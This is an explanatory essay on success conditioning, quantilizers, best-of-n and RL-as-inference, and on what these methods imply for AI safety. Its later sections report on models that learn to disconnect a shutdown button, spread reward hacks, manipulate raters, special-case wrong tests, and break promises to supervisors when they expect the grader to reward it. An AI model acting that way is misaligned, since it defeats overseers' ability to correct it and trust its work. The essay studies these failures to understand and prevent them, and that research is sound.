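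Bengio and colleagues partly concede the first point in their 2026 design. They have the Predictor forecast the effects of its own answers, and they rely on the training method to keep it from favouring any outcome. They also acknowledge that the network could contain knowledge it can't put into words, and that they haven't fully ruled out a hidden goal-seeking process that gives coherent explanations while distorting safety judgements.

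The proposal is also far from a finished system. Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting program must do but don't give an algorithm for it, and their design doesn't start from an existing language model. In July 2026, Bengio's research organisation LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale.

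## Is imitating success a form of optimization?

Conditioning on success improves a policy, even though it seems to avoid optimization because training only teaches the model to predict what demonstrators did when things went well. In the opening example with actions A and B, conditioning raised the success rate from 24% to 30%. Russo identified the optimization problem that this improvement solves, and found that a perfect imitator of success takes the same kind of step as some standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

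### A limited step towards success

A reinforcement learner usually has to change its policy gradually, because its data come from the old policy. Those data show how well each action worked when the old policy made all the later choices. A very different policy would reach other situations, where the estimates might be wrong. Trust-region methods such as TRPO therefore maximize the estimated improvement while keeping the new policy close to the old one, and PPO approximates this.

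Russo proves that success conditioning exactly solves a problem of this form:

maximise L(π) subject to D(π, π₀) ≤ I

L(π) is the estimated improvement of a new policy π over the behaviour policy π₀. It compares their choices in the situations that π₀ visits, assuming that π₀ chooses all later actions. D is the average change in the policy, and I is the average action-influence, or how much the choice of action affects the chance of success. Both averages weight each situation by how often it occurs in successful episodes.

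In a single situation, the change is the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π, π₀) = Σ (π(a) − π₀(a))² / π₀(a)

Dividing by π₀(a) makes it expensive to raise the probability of an action that the demonstrators rarely took. The action-influence is

(standard deviation of Q / average of Q)²

where Q is each action's chance of success, and each action counts as often as the demonstrators take it. The influence is zero if all actions succeed equally often, or if the demonstrators always do the same thing.

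TRPO requires the developer to choose the size of the limit, but in success conditioning the data determine it. A developer who deletes the failed episodes and imitates the rest therefore takes a trust-region step, perhaps without knowing it.

### Three equal quantities

Russo also proves that the estimated relative improvement, the chi-squared change and the action-influence are equal in every situation. The table compares the three quantities for actions A and B and for Russo's example, a choice between two slot machines that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The behaviour policy plays each machine equally often.

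| Quantity | Actions A and B | Two slot machines |
|---|---|---|
| Relative improvement | 0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25 | 0.00005 / 0.5 = 0.0001 |
| Policy change | 0.15²/0.9 + 0.15²/0.1 = 0.25 | 0.005²/0.5 + 0.005²/0.5 = 0.0001 |
| Action-influence | (0.12 / 0.24)² = 0.25 | (0.005 / 0.5)² = 0.0001 |

With the slot machines, the conditioned policy plays the better machine 50.5% of the time instead of 50%. This raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain.

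In a task with many steps, the true improvement from any situation is at least as large as the estimate, because the policy also makes better choices later. Exact success conditioning therefore never lowers the success rate, and when it fails, the policy hardly changes.

A developer could detect this failure with little extra work by measuring how much the policy changed. This only requires comparing the two models' probabilities on successful episodes the developer already has, whereas measuring the improvement directly requires running the new policy and judging the results. Russo leaves open how well this check works in large-scale training.

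### Why rare actions stay rare

Many reinforcement learning methods measure change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead:

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π₀(a))

The choice of measure matters most for rare actions. Suppose the demonstrators take some action with probability δ. Russo proves that under a fixed chi-squared limit, the highest probability a new policy can give that action shrinks in proportion to √δ as δ falls. Under a fixed KL limit, it shrinks in proportion to 1/log(1/δ), which is much slower. The table shows this highest probability when the limit on each measure is 0.25.

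| Original probability | Highest under chi-squared | Highest under KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.0001% | 0.05% | 2.7% |

Neither limit stops a policy from dropping an action that never succeeds. TRPO penalises dropping old actions because its KL formula has the two policies in the opposite order.

These figures assume a fixed limit, but under success conditioning the limit depends on the average success rate, V. Conditioning multiplies each action's probability by Q/V, where Q is that action's success rate, so no action can become more than 1/V times as likely. In the example with A and B, V is 24% and the maximum is about fourfold. Russo calls success conditioning conservative because the policy moves only as far as its improvement justifies, but the policy can still change enormously when success is very rare. Suppose only one action succeeds and the demonstrators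 take it once in a million attempts. The conditioned policy takes it every time, and the chi-squared change is about a million.

### What repetition does

In the opening example, four rounds of conditioning on fresh episodes raised the probability of B to 90%. The table's last column shows the relative improvement from the next round, which is also the action-influence at that point.

| Rounds | Probability of B | Success rate | Next relative improvement |
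|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 24% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 25% | 30% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 0.12 |
| 4 | 90% | 56% | 0.05 |

Progress speeds up at first because the demonstrators' strong preference for A had made it hard to see how much the choice mattered. It slows once the policy nearly always chooses B, leaving little variation to learn from.

For a choice with one step, Brun and Sun give the policy after k rounds as

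πₖ(a) ∝ π₀(a) × Q(a)ᵏ

The better action's advantage therefore compounds, however small. With the two slot machines, the odds of choosing the better one improve by only 2% per round, so it takes 110 rounds to reach a 90% chance of choosing it.

Brun and Sun also give an upper limit on the number of rounds the process needs. For A and B, their formula guarantees a success rate within one percentage point of the best after seven rounds, and the exact calculation gives six. In tasks with many steps, this worst-case limit can be enormous. Standard planning algorithms need far fewer rounds when they know how the environment works. Brun and Sun see the slowness as partly an advantage, because it avoids sudden changes in behaviour.

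Repetition also helps with the chess sacrifice that amateurs rarely follow up correctly. Suppose they play the sacrifice in half their games, follow it up correctly in 20% of those, and win only when they do. When they play the other move, they win half the time. After one round of conditioning on a win, the model learns to always follow up correctly, since no other follow-up wins. In that round it plays the sacrifice less often, 29% of the time instead of 50%, because amateurs won less often with it than with the other move. But with the correct follow-up the sacrifice always wins, so its share rises to 44% in the second round and 62% in the third.

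By the same arithmetic, imitating success also spreads habits that merely accompany it. If half of a model's answers are cheerful, and cheerful answers succeed 30% of the time while the others succeed 20% of the time, then 60% of the successful answers are cheerful, even if the tone didn't help. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this effect in a small simulated policy trained with GRPO. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, but traits that accompanied good actions became more common, traits that accompanied poor ones became rarer, and traits that no action displayed couldn't spread.

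### The link to REINFORCE

REINFORCE is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that repeatedly lets the policy act and then adjusts the network in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Russo proves that, for the first adjustment after collecting data, imitating the successes gives the same direction:

direction that best improves the imitation = (1 / success rate) × direction that best raises success

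The factor in front changes only the size of the step. Suppose a network has one adjustable number, the log-odds of B. When B has a 10% probability, a small increase in that number raises the success rate by 0.036 per unit and improves the fit to the successful episodes by 0.15 per unit, which is 0.036 divided by the success rate of 0.24.

The match lasts for one adjustment. After that, the imitator and the reinforcement learner differ here in how often the developer collects new episodes. If the developer collects them after every adjustment, the procedure is REINFORCE and the policy moves towards choosing B every time. If the developer keeps training on the original successes, the probability of choosing B stops rising at 25%.

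Collecting new data can take many more resources than training further on old data. Russo points out that an old policy's successes go out of date for REINFORCE but remain exactly the right examples for a model learning to imitate them.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses similar arithmetic to forecast how a language model's behaviour will change under GRPO. In its formula, a behaviour gains weight in proportion to its frequency times its advantage. For B, that is again 10% × 0.36 = 0.036. A related formula forecasts faster improvement when a model's attempts at the same task earn widely varying rewards, much as higher action-influence means more improvement in Russo's identity. After the team fitted one constant to a single training run, its forecasts correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

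### Thresholds as proxy rewards

Conditioning on success requires a yes-or-no label, but many tasks have graded returns. Russo describes a way to convert them, in which the developer scales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labels each episode a success with a probability equal to its scaled return. An episode with a scaled return of 0.7 has a 70% chance of the label. The success rate then equals the average scaled return, so conditioning on the label can't lower that average.

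This would have avoided the earlier failure, in which a model asked for a return of 10 always gambled. With returns divided by 10, the safe action gets the label 10% of the time and the gamble gets it 1% of the time. A model conditioned on the label chooses the safe action 91% of the time and averages a return of 0.92, up from 0.55 for the demonstrators.

Developers more often count an episode as a success if its return exceeds a threshold. Russo treats the threshold as a proxy reward, a measurable score used in place of the real aim, and proves that in any situation

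improvement with the proxy / improvement with faithful labels = √(proxy influence / faithful influence) × correlation

Each influence measures how sharply its label separates the actions, and the correlation measures how closely the two labels agree in rating them. A threshold can therefore help by separating the actions more sharply, as long as it still favours the right ones. In the gambling example, a threshold just below 10 separates the actions more sharply than faithful labels do, but it rates them in the opposite order, so the correlation is −1. The ratio is about −1.2, and the average return drops from 0.55 to 0.1.

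Russo illustrates the trade-off with 100 slot machines that a behaviour policy plays equally often. One special machine usually returns close to 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5 but tend to return either very little or almost 1. Faithful labels raise the probability of choosing the special machine from 1% to about 1.8%. A threshold of 0.8 raises it to about 3%, because the special machine exceeds 0.8 on 92% of plays and a typical other machine does so on only 30%.

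At a threshold of 0.99, the special machine exceeds the threshold on only about 1.5% of plays, compared with roughly 6% for a typical other machine, so the probability of choosing it drops to about 0.2%. The average return is now lower than it was before conditioning. The loss is limited in this example because every other machine still averages 0.5, but the general formula doesn't guarantee such a limit.

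The example also explains why moderate filtering, such as keeping the best 10% of episodes, can work well even though conditioning on the highest recorded return is risky. Decision transformers condition on a particular return instead of any return above a threshold, but Russo expects the same trade-off to apply.

### Reinforcement learning as inference

Russo describes conditioning as optimization. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, had approached the connection from the other side. Developers who train a language model on human preferences often add a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀. The training then maximises

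average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy would write only the highest-scoring text, over and over. With it, the best policy is

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where x is a complete text, r(x) is its reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

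The proof rewrites the training objective as a constant minus β × KL(π, π*), so the objective is highest when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof in a few lines.

For a one-step choice, success conditioning is a special case of this formula. If the reward is the logarithm of an action's success rate and β is 1, then exp(r/β) equals the success rate, and B goes from 10% to 25%. Weakening the penalty has the same effect as running more rounds of success conditioning. For example, setting β to 1/4 raises B to 90%, as four rounds would.

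A return-conditioned model can also reach π*. In an appendix to *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks describes sampling a target return with probability proportional to its frequency in the data times exp(return), then conditioning the model on it. In a task without luck, this gives the same policy as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Lee and colleagues' Atari model favoured high returns in a similar way, but chose a new target return at every step.

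Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward without the penalty ruins the model, while some methods that aim directly at a distribution like π* work well and are not reinforcement learning. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, extends the idea to quality labels, which it treats as another way to condition a model on preferences.

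But the equation can be read as describing either inference or optimization, so it doesn't show that inference is the truer description. The optimization can also be strong even if we call the result a Bayesian update. As β approaches zero, π* puts almost all its probability on the highest-scoring text, just as unpenalised reinforcement learning would.

The equation also describes where training would end up if it fully succeeded. Hubinger and colleagues point out that, in practice, an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why reward in real training rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

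### Inference that counts on luck

An older tradition, control as inference, applies the same idea to robots and games. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable to every step that indicates whether the step was optimal. The probability of a yes is proportional to exp(reward). Conditioning on a yes at every step gives the actions a policy should take.

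If all courses of action in a task without luck start out equally likely, conditioning on success gives each one a probability proportional to exp(total reward). Levine shows that the resulting policy maximises reward plus entropy, a measure of how varied its actions are. Scaling up the rewards makes entropy matter less, and in the limit the policy is that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

Luck breaks the match, because conditioning on a good result also changes what the calculation assumes about the environment. In the gambling example, the calculation values the gamble at

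log(0.01 × exp(10) + 0.99 × exp(0)) ≈ 5.4

although its average return is 0.1. The safe action has a value of 1, so a policy that started out indifferent would gamble almost 99% of the time. Levine compares this to an agent that believes it has some control over chance.

The remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and let only the policy change. The gamble's value then falls to its true average of 0.1, and the policy chooses the safe action 71% of the time. This version approximates inference and requires the dynamic programming of a conventional reinforcement learner.

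Russo's success conditioning avoids this error without dynamic programming, because an action's success rate already averages over good and bad luck. However, it updates the behaviour policy only once, while Levine's method continues until it has solved the new control problem.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Optimization doesn't require training. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to the same prompt, a program scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. If 24% of answers are correct and the program can recognise them, choosing from ten gives a correct answer 94% of the time. With a large enough n, this is the same as conditioning on success. The method suits text better than robotics because the program can discard a bad draft, but a robot can't undo a mistake such as dropping a cup.

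Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, calculate how far this selection moves the output from the original model's. The KL divergence is at most

log(n) − (n − 1)/n

which is 0.64 for the best of 4 and 3.6 for the best of 100. Earlier papers had treated this formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues give a counterexample with two equally likely answers. Always picking the better one gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69, and no amount of sampling can exceed that.

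They also prove that the chosen answer beats a new answer from the original model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 80% for the best of 4. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, best-of-n comes close to the best policy that reinforcement learning could find within the same KL limit.

By Russo's measure, best-of-n is a larger step than the example with A and B. Bounds in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) imply a chi-squared change of up to 1.3 for the best of 4 and up to 49 for the best of 100. Conditioning on an answer in the top 1% would give a change of 99.

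The scoring program is usually a proxy too. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that when the scores contain errors, a large enough n can make the chosen answers worse. In their tests on school mathematics, accuracy first rose with n and then fell, while the predicted scores kept rising. They prevented the decline by adding a penalty based on chi-squared, the measure of change that also appears in Russo's theorem. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge answers by how often they win comparisons. They too find that best-of-n is open to reward hacking, and they propose a variant that provably removes it.

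### How exact does the imitation have to be?

Russo's guarantees apply to a model that conditions perfectly, and real models learn from limited data. Russo proves one result about imperfect imitation. If a model's prediction loss on successful episodes is higher than a perfect imitator's by Δ, then

difference in success rate ≤ √(M × Δ / 2)

M reflects how luck changes the situations that come up. It is 1 for a language model writing a single reply, where luck plays no part.

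For A and B, perfect conditioning gains 6 percentage points. Δ has to be below 0.0072 to guarantee any of that gain. Δ is the total over a whole episode, so for a similar gain on a reply of 1,000 tokens, the average excess loss would have to be below about 0.000007 per token. A model can do well with a larger Δ, but then the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement. The guarantees also don't cover a request for a return that no episode in the data achieved.

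### What happens inside the model

These results describe which actions an ideal policy takes and how often. A table that listed every situation and the actions that led to success there would satisfy Russo's theorem, and a table does no planning and has no goals. A neural network might produce the same probabilities by looking ahead and comparing outcomes. Marks gives the example of a model that predicts human players by planning three moves ahead in a simulation of the game. Such a model would contain a planner even though its developer trained it only to imitate.

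The other equivalences also don't show that the model itself optimizes. Korbak and colleagues' proof doesn't show that a language model performs Bayesian updates internally, and Levine's "optimal" variable is a mathematical device that no agent has to represent. In best-of-n sampling, the language model doesn't change, and a separate program selects among its outputs.

Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a trained model pursues reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions acted more in line with what the grader rewarded, which suggests that training made the model's behavior depend more on what earns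 reward.

The forum post *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when this should happen. In the model, a policy can score well through habits that suit particular tasks, or by reasoning about what will earn reward. More varied training favours this reasoning, even when it starts out rare. One round of conditioning on a fixed set of human successes does little to spread the reasoning if the demonstrators seldom used it, but many rounds of conditioning on the policy's own successes could make it common.

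## Does conditioning avoid the dangers of outcome optimization?

Russo's theorem shows that conditioning on success can change the demonstrators' policy only by a limited amount. This limit applies to harmful as well as useful behaviour. If demonstrators hardly ever do something harmful, a perfect imitator of their successes will rarely do it either, unless success was rare.

AI safety researchers made this argument about a proposed kind of agent, the quantilizer, several years before the first decision transformer. Jessica Taylor devised it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal. A quantilizer is a compromise between copying a person and maximising a score. It starts with the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It then ranks them by expected score and picks one at random from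 a top fraction, such as the top 10% or 1%.

### The quantilizer bound

A return-conditioned model resembles a quantilizer that ranks whole episodes by the return they earned. Let q be the fraction of the demonstrators' episodes that meet the developer's request. Then

P(bad | request met) = P(bad and request met) / q ≤ P(bad) / q

The inequality holds because the bad episodes that meet the request are a subset of all bad episodes. Conditioning therefore makes any bad behaviour at most 1/q times as likely.

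Suppose demonstrators cause a disaster in one episode out of a million. The top 1% of those episodes number 10,000, so even if the disaster is among them, a model asked for a top-1% result causes a disaster in at most one in 10,000 episodes. But if the developer asks for a result that only one episode in a million achieved, that episode may have been the disaster, so the upper limit on the chance of disaster is 100%.

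The bound holds even for a proxy reward that favours disasters, so the developer doesn't need to know what is wrong with the proxy. Taylor proved a matching limit on average harm. Sampling from the top 10% of actions causes, on average, at most 10 times as much harm as sampling from the original mixture of actions, and sampling from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much.

Best-of-n sampling has the same kind of limit. It can choose a bad answer only if the model drafts one, so choosing the best of 100 drafts makes a bad answer at most 100 times as likely as it would be in a single draft.

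MIRI contrasts quantilizers with satisficers, which accept any action that scores above a threshold. A satisficer might meet its threshold by building a second agent that maximises the score. A quantilizer could do this too, but few of the people whose behaviour it starts from would, and it would do so at most 1/q times as often as they do.

A developer who uses a decision transformer normally requests a specific return, not a percentile, so they may not know what value of q the request corresponds to. If the requested return is higher than any in the data, the developer can't work out q from the data.

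### Repeated choices and hidden costs

The bound applies to a single selection, and the risk can compound when an agent selects repeatedly. Suppose a harmful plan takes six steps, and people who reach each step take it 10% of the time, so one person in a million completes the plan. If continuing always has the highest expected score, an agent that picks from the top 10% of actions at each step will complete the plan every time. If it instead picks once from the top 10% of complete episodes, it will complete the plan at most once in 100,000 episodes. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers do badly.

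In a task without luck, a perfect return-conditioned model avoids this problem because the request covers the whole episode. Retraining the model on its own results brings the problem back. If the developer requests the top 1% in each round, a disaster that originally had a one in a million chance could reach one in 10,000 after the first round and one in 100 after the second. After the third, the upper bound on its probability is 1, so the bound no longer limits the risk.

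Another difficulty is that the proxy reward may leave out ordinary costs as well as rare disasters. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, treats the true score as the proxy score plus a hidden part that the developer didn't measure. If the hidden part is never positive and costs the demonstrators k points on average, then

average true score ≥ average proxy score − k/q

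With invented proxy scores and a k of 1 point, the guarantee works out as follows.

| Episodes imitated | Average proxy score | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 1 | 29 |
| Best 10% | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Best 1% | 60 | 100 | −40 |

The model trained on the best 1% might still be the best of the three, but the developer can't guarantee it. A moderate request has the highest guaranteed score here because the possible hidden harm grows faster than the proxy improves.

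This guarantee fails if the proxy also misses benefits. Suppose 90 careful workers each bring a hidden benefit of 10 points, and 10 reckless workers each cause a hidden loss of 90 points. The hidden effects average zero, so the demonstrations look adequate. But if the reckless workers have the best proxy scores, imitating the top 10% loses 90 hidden points per episode. The 1/q bound still holds, because reckless work has become only ten times as common, going from 10% of episodes to all of them.

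*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects quantilizers on the grounds that they would probably lose a lot of performance, because they restrict an agent's planning everywhere, including where planning is harmless. The restriction has to be broad if nobody knows in advance which high-scoring plans are harmful.

### The shutdown game

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. A simple game shows when conditioning would produce the same behaviour. One player tries to win while another may press a button that ends the first player's game. The first player can disconnect the button at the start.

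Suppose 1% of the recorded players disconnect it, and they win half the time. The rest also win half the time when they aren't shut down. The table gives the results for 100,000 players.

| Chance of shutdown if the button works | Winners who disconnected it | Winners who left it alone | Share of winners who disconnected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 44,550 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 500 | 24,750 | 2.0% |
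| 99% | 500 | 495 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 500 | about 50 | 91% |

In the first row, disconnecting the button raises a player's chance of winning from 45% to 50%. A reinforcement learner that discovered this would end up disconnecting it every time. A model conditioned on winning disconnects it only 1.1% of the time, because nearly all winners left it connected. The model has no aversion to shutdown beyond what it copied from the players.

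In the last row, nearly all winners disconnect the button, so asking for a win is practically asking for the button to be disconnected. The 1/q bound gives no protection here, because only about one player in 180 wins.

A request for a very high score can have the same effect even if shutdown is unlikely at any one moment. Suppose the second player has a 1% chance of pressing the button at each step, and the first player earns a point for each step survived. About 37% of first players whose button still works survive 100 steps, but only about 1 in 23,000 survive 1,000. If 1% of first players disconnect the button, they make up 2.7% of those who reach 100 points and 99.6% of those who reach 1,000.

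If no recorded game lasted 1,000 steps, a model might still infer from the shorter games that a score of 1,000 requires disconnecting the button. Exact conditioning would never choose an action that nobody took, but a neural network that generalises well to unprecedented scores might. The danger comes from the same ability that would make it useful to request such scores.

Repeated training can produce the behaviour without an extreme request. Suppose each new model learns only from the previous model's wins. In the first row of the table, each round then multiplies the odds of disconnecting the button by 50/45, and after 44 rounds the model disconnects it in more than half of its games. The model could also start with this habit if its training data came from a reinforcement learner that already had it.

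Lowering the temperature can reduce or increase the danger. At a temperature of 0.5, a 1.1% chance of disconnecting the button falls to about 0.01%, while a 91% chance rises to about 99%.

### Marks's case for conditioned agents

In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks compares two ways to make a picture of a cat. If a program adjusts an image until a classifier is as confident as possible that it is a cat, the result is a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. A model that has learned what pictures look like produces a normal picture when given the caption "cat". Marks hoped that conditioning would similarly lead agents to normal situations with high scores instead of bizarre ones with the highest score.

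Marks gives several reasons to expect safer behaviour. The model learns from recordings, so it doesn't break things while finding out how they work. The recordings also reflect preferences that the score omits. If the demonstrators never knocked over a vase, a model that imitates them is unlikely to knock one over, even when doing so would save time. The same applies to deception and resisting shutdown, if the demonstrators avoided them.

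These advantages apply only to tasks that people can demonstrate safely, even if badly. Marks thought this plausible for tending a kitchen or running a company but less so for managing a power grid. A commenter on the post pointed out that conditioned agents, as is usual with imitation, also recover poorly from mistakes such as drifting too close to a vase that the demonstrators avoided.

How the developer chooses the target return affects the risk. Marks describes three rules:

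- **A fixed return.** The developer picks a satisfactory score and keeps requesting it, which makes the model resemble a satisficer.
- **A percentile.** The program requests a result in, say, the top 5% of past episodes. The target rises as the model improves. Marks preferred this rule, which makes the model resemble a quantilizer.
- **A weighted draw.** The program favours high returns in proportion to exp(return). Marks was more nervous about this rule because it resembles direct optimization.

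Suppose that out of 1,000 episodes, 950 earned 5 points, 49 earned 10 points, and one earned 20 points through a reward hack. A perfect model given a fixed request for 10 points never uses the hack. With the percentile rule, it imitates the top 50 episodes and uses the hack 2% of the time. With the weighted draw, it uses the hack 99.7% of the time, because exp(20) is about 22,000 times exp(10).

### How fast would one reward hack spread?

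Marks expected the percentile rule to give people time to notice a problem during practice. In Marks's example, a model learns from its last 10,000 episodes and the program requests a result in the top 5%. The model finds a reward hack by chance and gets far more reward than ever before. Only one of the 500 episodes in the top 5% is now a hack. A model that hacked every time would predict the other 499 badly, so training should make the hack only slightly more likely.

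The writer Gwern Branwen disagreed in the comments, arguing that a large decision transformer learns how its environment works as well as what players did, and can therefore change its strategy after a single experience. A rat that has learned a maze can do the same when it finds food in a new place. Someone could even tell a sufficiently capable model about an exploit it has never used.

Branwen also thought that one extraordinary score would change what the model treats as a good result. If scores had always been around 100 and one episode earned 10,000, the model would revise its estimate of the range of possible scores. Its estimate of a top-5% result would jump, and its behaviour would switch immediately.

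Marks replied that Branwen had misread the algorithm. The program, not the model, calculates the target return from stored episodes. Training teaches the model to act as it did in past episodes with that return, not to do whatever makes the return most likely.

Marks is right about a perfect model under the percentile rule, and we can estimate how fast hacking would spread. Suppose each new episode replaces the oldest one and the model hacks exactly as often as the top 500 episodes do. At first it hacks about once in 500 episodes. Each hack makes the next more likely, so on average the top 500 contain only hacks after about 3,400 new episodes. At one episode per minute, people would have a little over two days to intervene, but only a few minutes if the system ran thousands of episodes in parallel.

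Branwen's conclusion is more accurate for the published online decision transformer, which conditions on a fixed return of twice what an expert earns. If a hack is the only episode that has earned that much, a perfect model should copy it immediately. Branwen's point about generalisation also applies to real networks under any of the rules, because nobody can guarantee that a network trained to predict past episodes hasn't learned to plan.

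To slow the change, Marks suggested always keeping some of the training data human, for example half. That wouldn't be enough in this example, because 500 hacked episodes would still fit into the half that the model produced. Marks also suggested having people give low ratings to early attempts at deception, which would work only if the attempts were clumsy enough for people to recognise.

### Asking for the best rating

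The case for conditioning is strongest when people regularly achieve the requested result. Reinforcement learning on human ratings pushes a model toward the highest rating it can get, including by exploiting the raters' biases. A model conditioned on a rating that good answers often receive is much less likely to exploit those biases.

Suppose a model writes a million answers, of which 100 manipulate the rater and score 10 out of 10. Of the honest answers, 20,000 score at least 9, but only ten score 10. The conditioned model is manipulative 0.5% of the time if the developer asks for a score of at least 9, and 91% of the time if the developer asks for a 10.

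At that point, using conditioning makes little difference. The answers with the highest ratings are mostly manipulative, so any method that reliably finds them will find manipulation. Conditioning is safer to the extent that it stops short of the highest ratings, which also limits how much it can achieve.

Practice may not avoid this problem. The developer can keep asking for moderately good results while the average improves, but after enough rounds such a result may be one that no person ever achieved. The original human behaviour would then no longer be evidence that it is safe.

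### Experiments with quantilizers

Marks proposed several experiments to test these ideas. In one, people would demonstrate simple tasks that have a known loophole, such as a tomato-watering game in which the agent can put a bucket over its head so that every tomato appears to be watered. Researchers would check whether the trained model avoids the loophole, then let it practise and record whether hacking appears suddenly or gradually. They would compare it with agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

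Another proposal was to repeat an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a language model against a fixed model of human preferences, and it learned to write text summaries that scored well but that people didn't like. Marks wanted to know how quickly such summaries would appear if the model were conditioned on just a top-5% result. Huang and colleagues found a similar weakness in best-of-n sampling.

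Carey had already compared quantilizers with imitation and reinforcement learning in 2019, though without the practice stage. The study used three tasks with misleading proxy rewards. In each one, the reinforcement learner earned a high proxy score in a way that the designer didn't want:

- In a driving game, the proxy rewarded being far to the right. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line.
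- A one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward. It leaned until it fell over instead of hopping.
- In a pinball video game, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely and scored points. The true score included a penalty for this trick.

Carey built the quantilizers by cloning the human episodes with the best proxy scores. The quantilizers had higher true scores than the reinforcement learners on all three tasks. But they did substantially better than plain imitation only on the robot task, and only when they learned from the best 1% of episodes. On the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than a model that imitated everyone.

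The pinball result is disappointing because pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that the guarantee assumes exact knowledge of how people behave, while the real quantilizers learned an approximation from limited recordings. The results support the claim that staying close to human behavior prevents the worst reward hacking, but they give much weaker support to the hope that a quantilizer will also outperform people.

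### Reward hacking learned from clean examples

Removing every example of cheating may not make imitation safe. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) found a case where doing so made cheating more common.

They gave GPT-4o mini simple programming problems, each with several test cases, one of which was wrong. An honest program would fail the wrong test. The model could pass it only by writing special code for that case. The experiment then had three steps:

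1. The team told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat. It cheated on 28% of the problems.
2. They kept only honest solutions, checking them with another language model and by hand. This left 146 examples, including the model's written reasoning.
3. They trained the model on these examples but removed the instruction to cheat.

The trained model cheated more often than the original on new problems of the same type. When the team trained on the same solutions but kept the instruction, cheating became less common.

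The model's reasoning probably explains this. It mentioned the tests in half of the examples, and in about a third the model said it intended to pass them. In some, the model considered writing special code and then decided against it. Training reinforced these thoughts along with the honest answers. The instruction that would have accounted for the thoughts was absent, roughly the reverse of inoculation prompting, so the model learned to think about cheating by default.

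The same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had cheated often to begin with. Still, every model cheated more than it did after training with the instruction left in. Azarbal and colleagues studied only this kind of programming task and don't think the effect explains why leading models cheat today. Training on the programs without the reasoning would directly test their explanation, and Azarbal agreed in the comments that this would be valuable.

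Conditioning on good outcomes has the same problem, because the model learns from everything in an episode and the "success" label describes only how it ended. The 1/q bound doesn't help either, because it compares the conditioned model with the policy that produced the data, and here that policy was told to cheat.

### Reward-seeking after reinforcement learning

The more serious documented failures come from reinforcement learning. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, language models trained on four kinds of game with built-in loopholes often learned to exploit them without being told to. Such a hack could be a habit that training happened to reward. A reward-seeking model goes further by acting on its beliefs about what the grader will reward, so it may find new hacks when those beliefs change.

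To detect this, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The team used documents rather than prompts because a model that reads about a grader in its prompt may suspect a test. In one example, a model identified the stated preference as a trap and did what it thought the testers wanted.

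Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The table shows how often two versions of o3 broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it thought honesty would earn reward. The shift towards the grader's preferences also appeared in tests of programming style, but the model's behavior changed comparatively little when users and developers disagreed and no grader was involved. This suggests that training increased the grader's influence in particular rather than making the model more impressionable in general.

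The researchers also compared an ordinary version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version that other researchers had trained to reward hack. Changing a model's beliefs about the grader shifted the ordinary model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points and the reward-hacking model's by 86.

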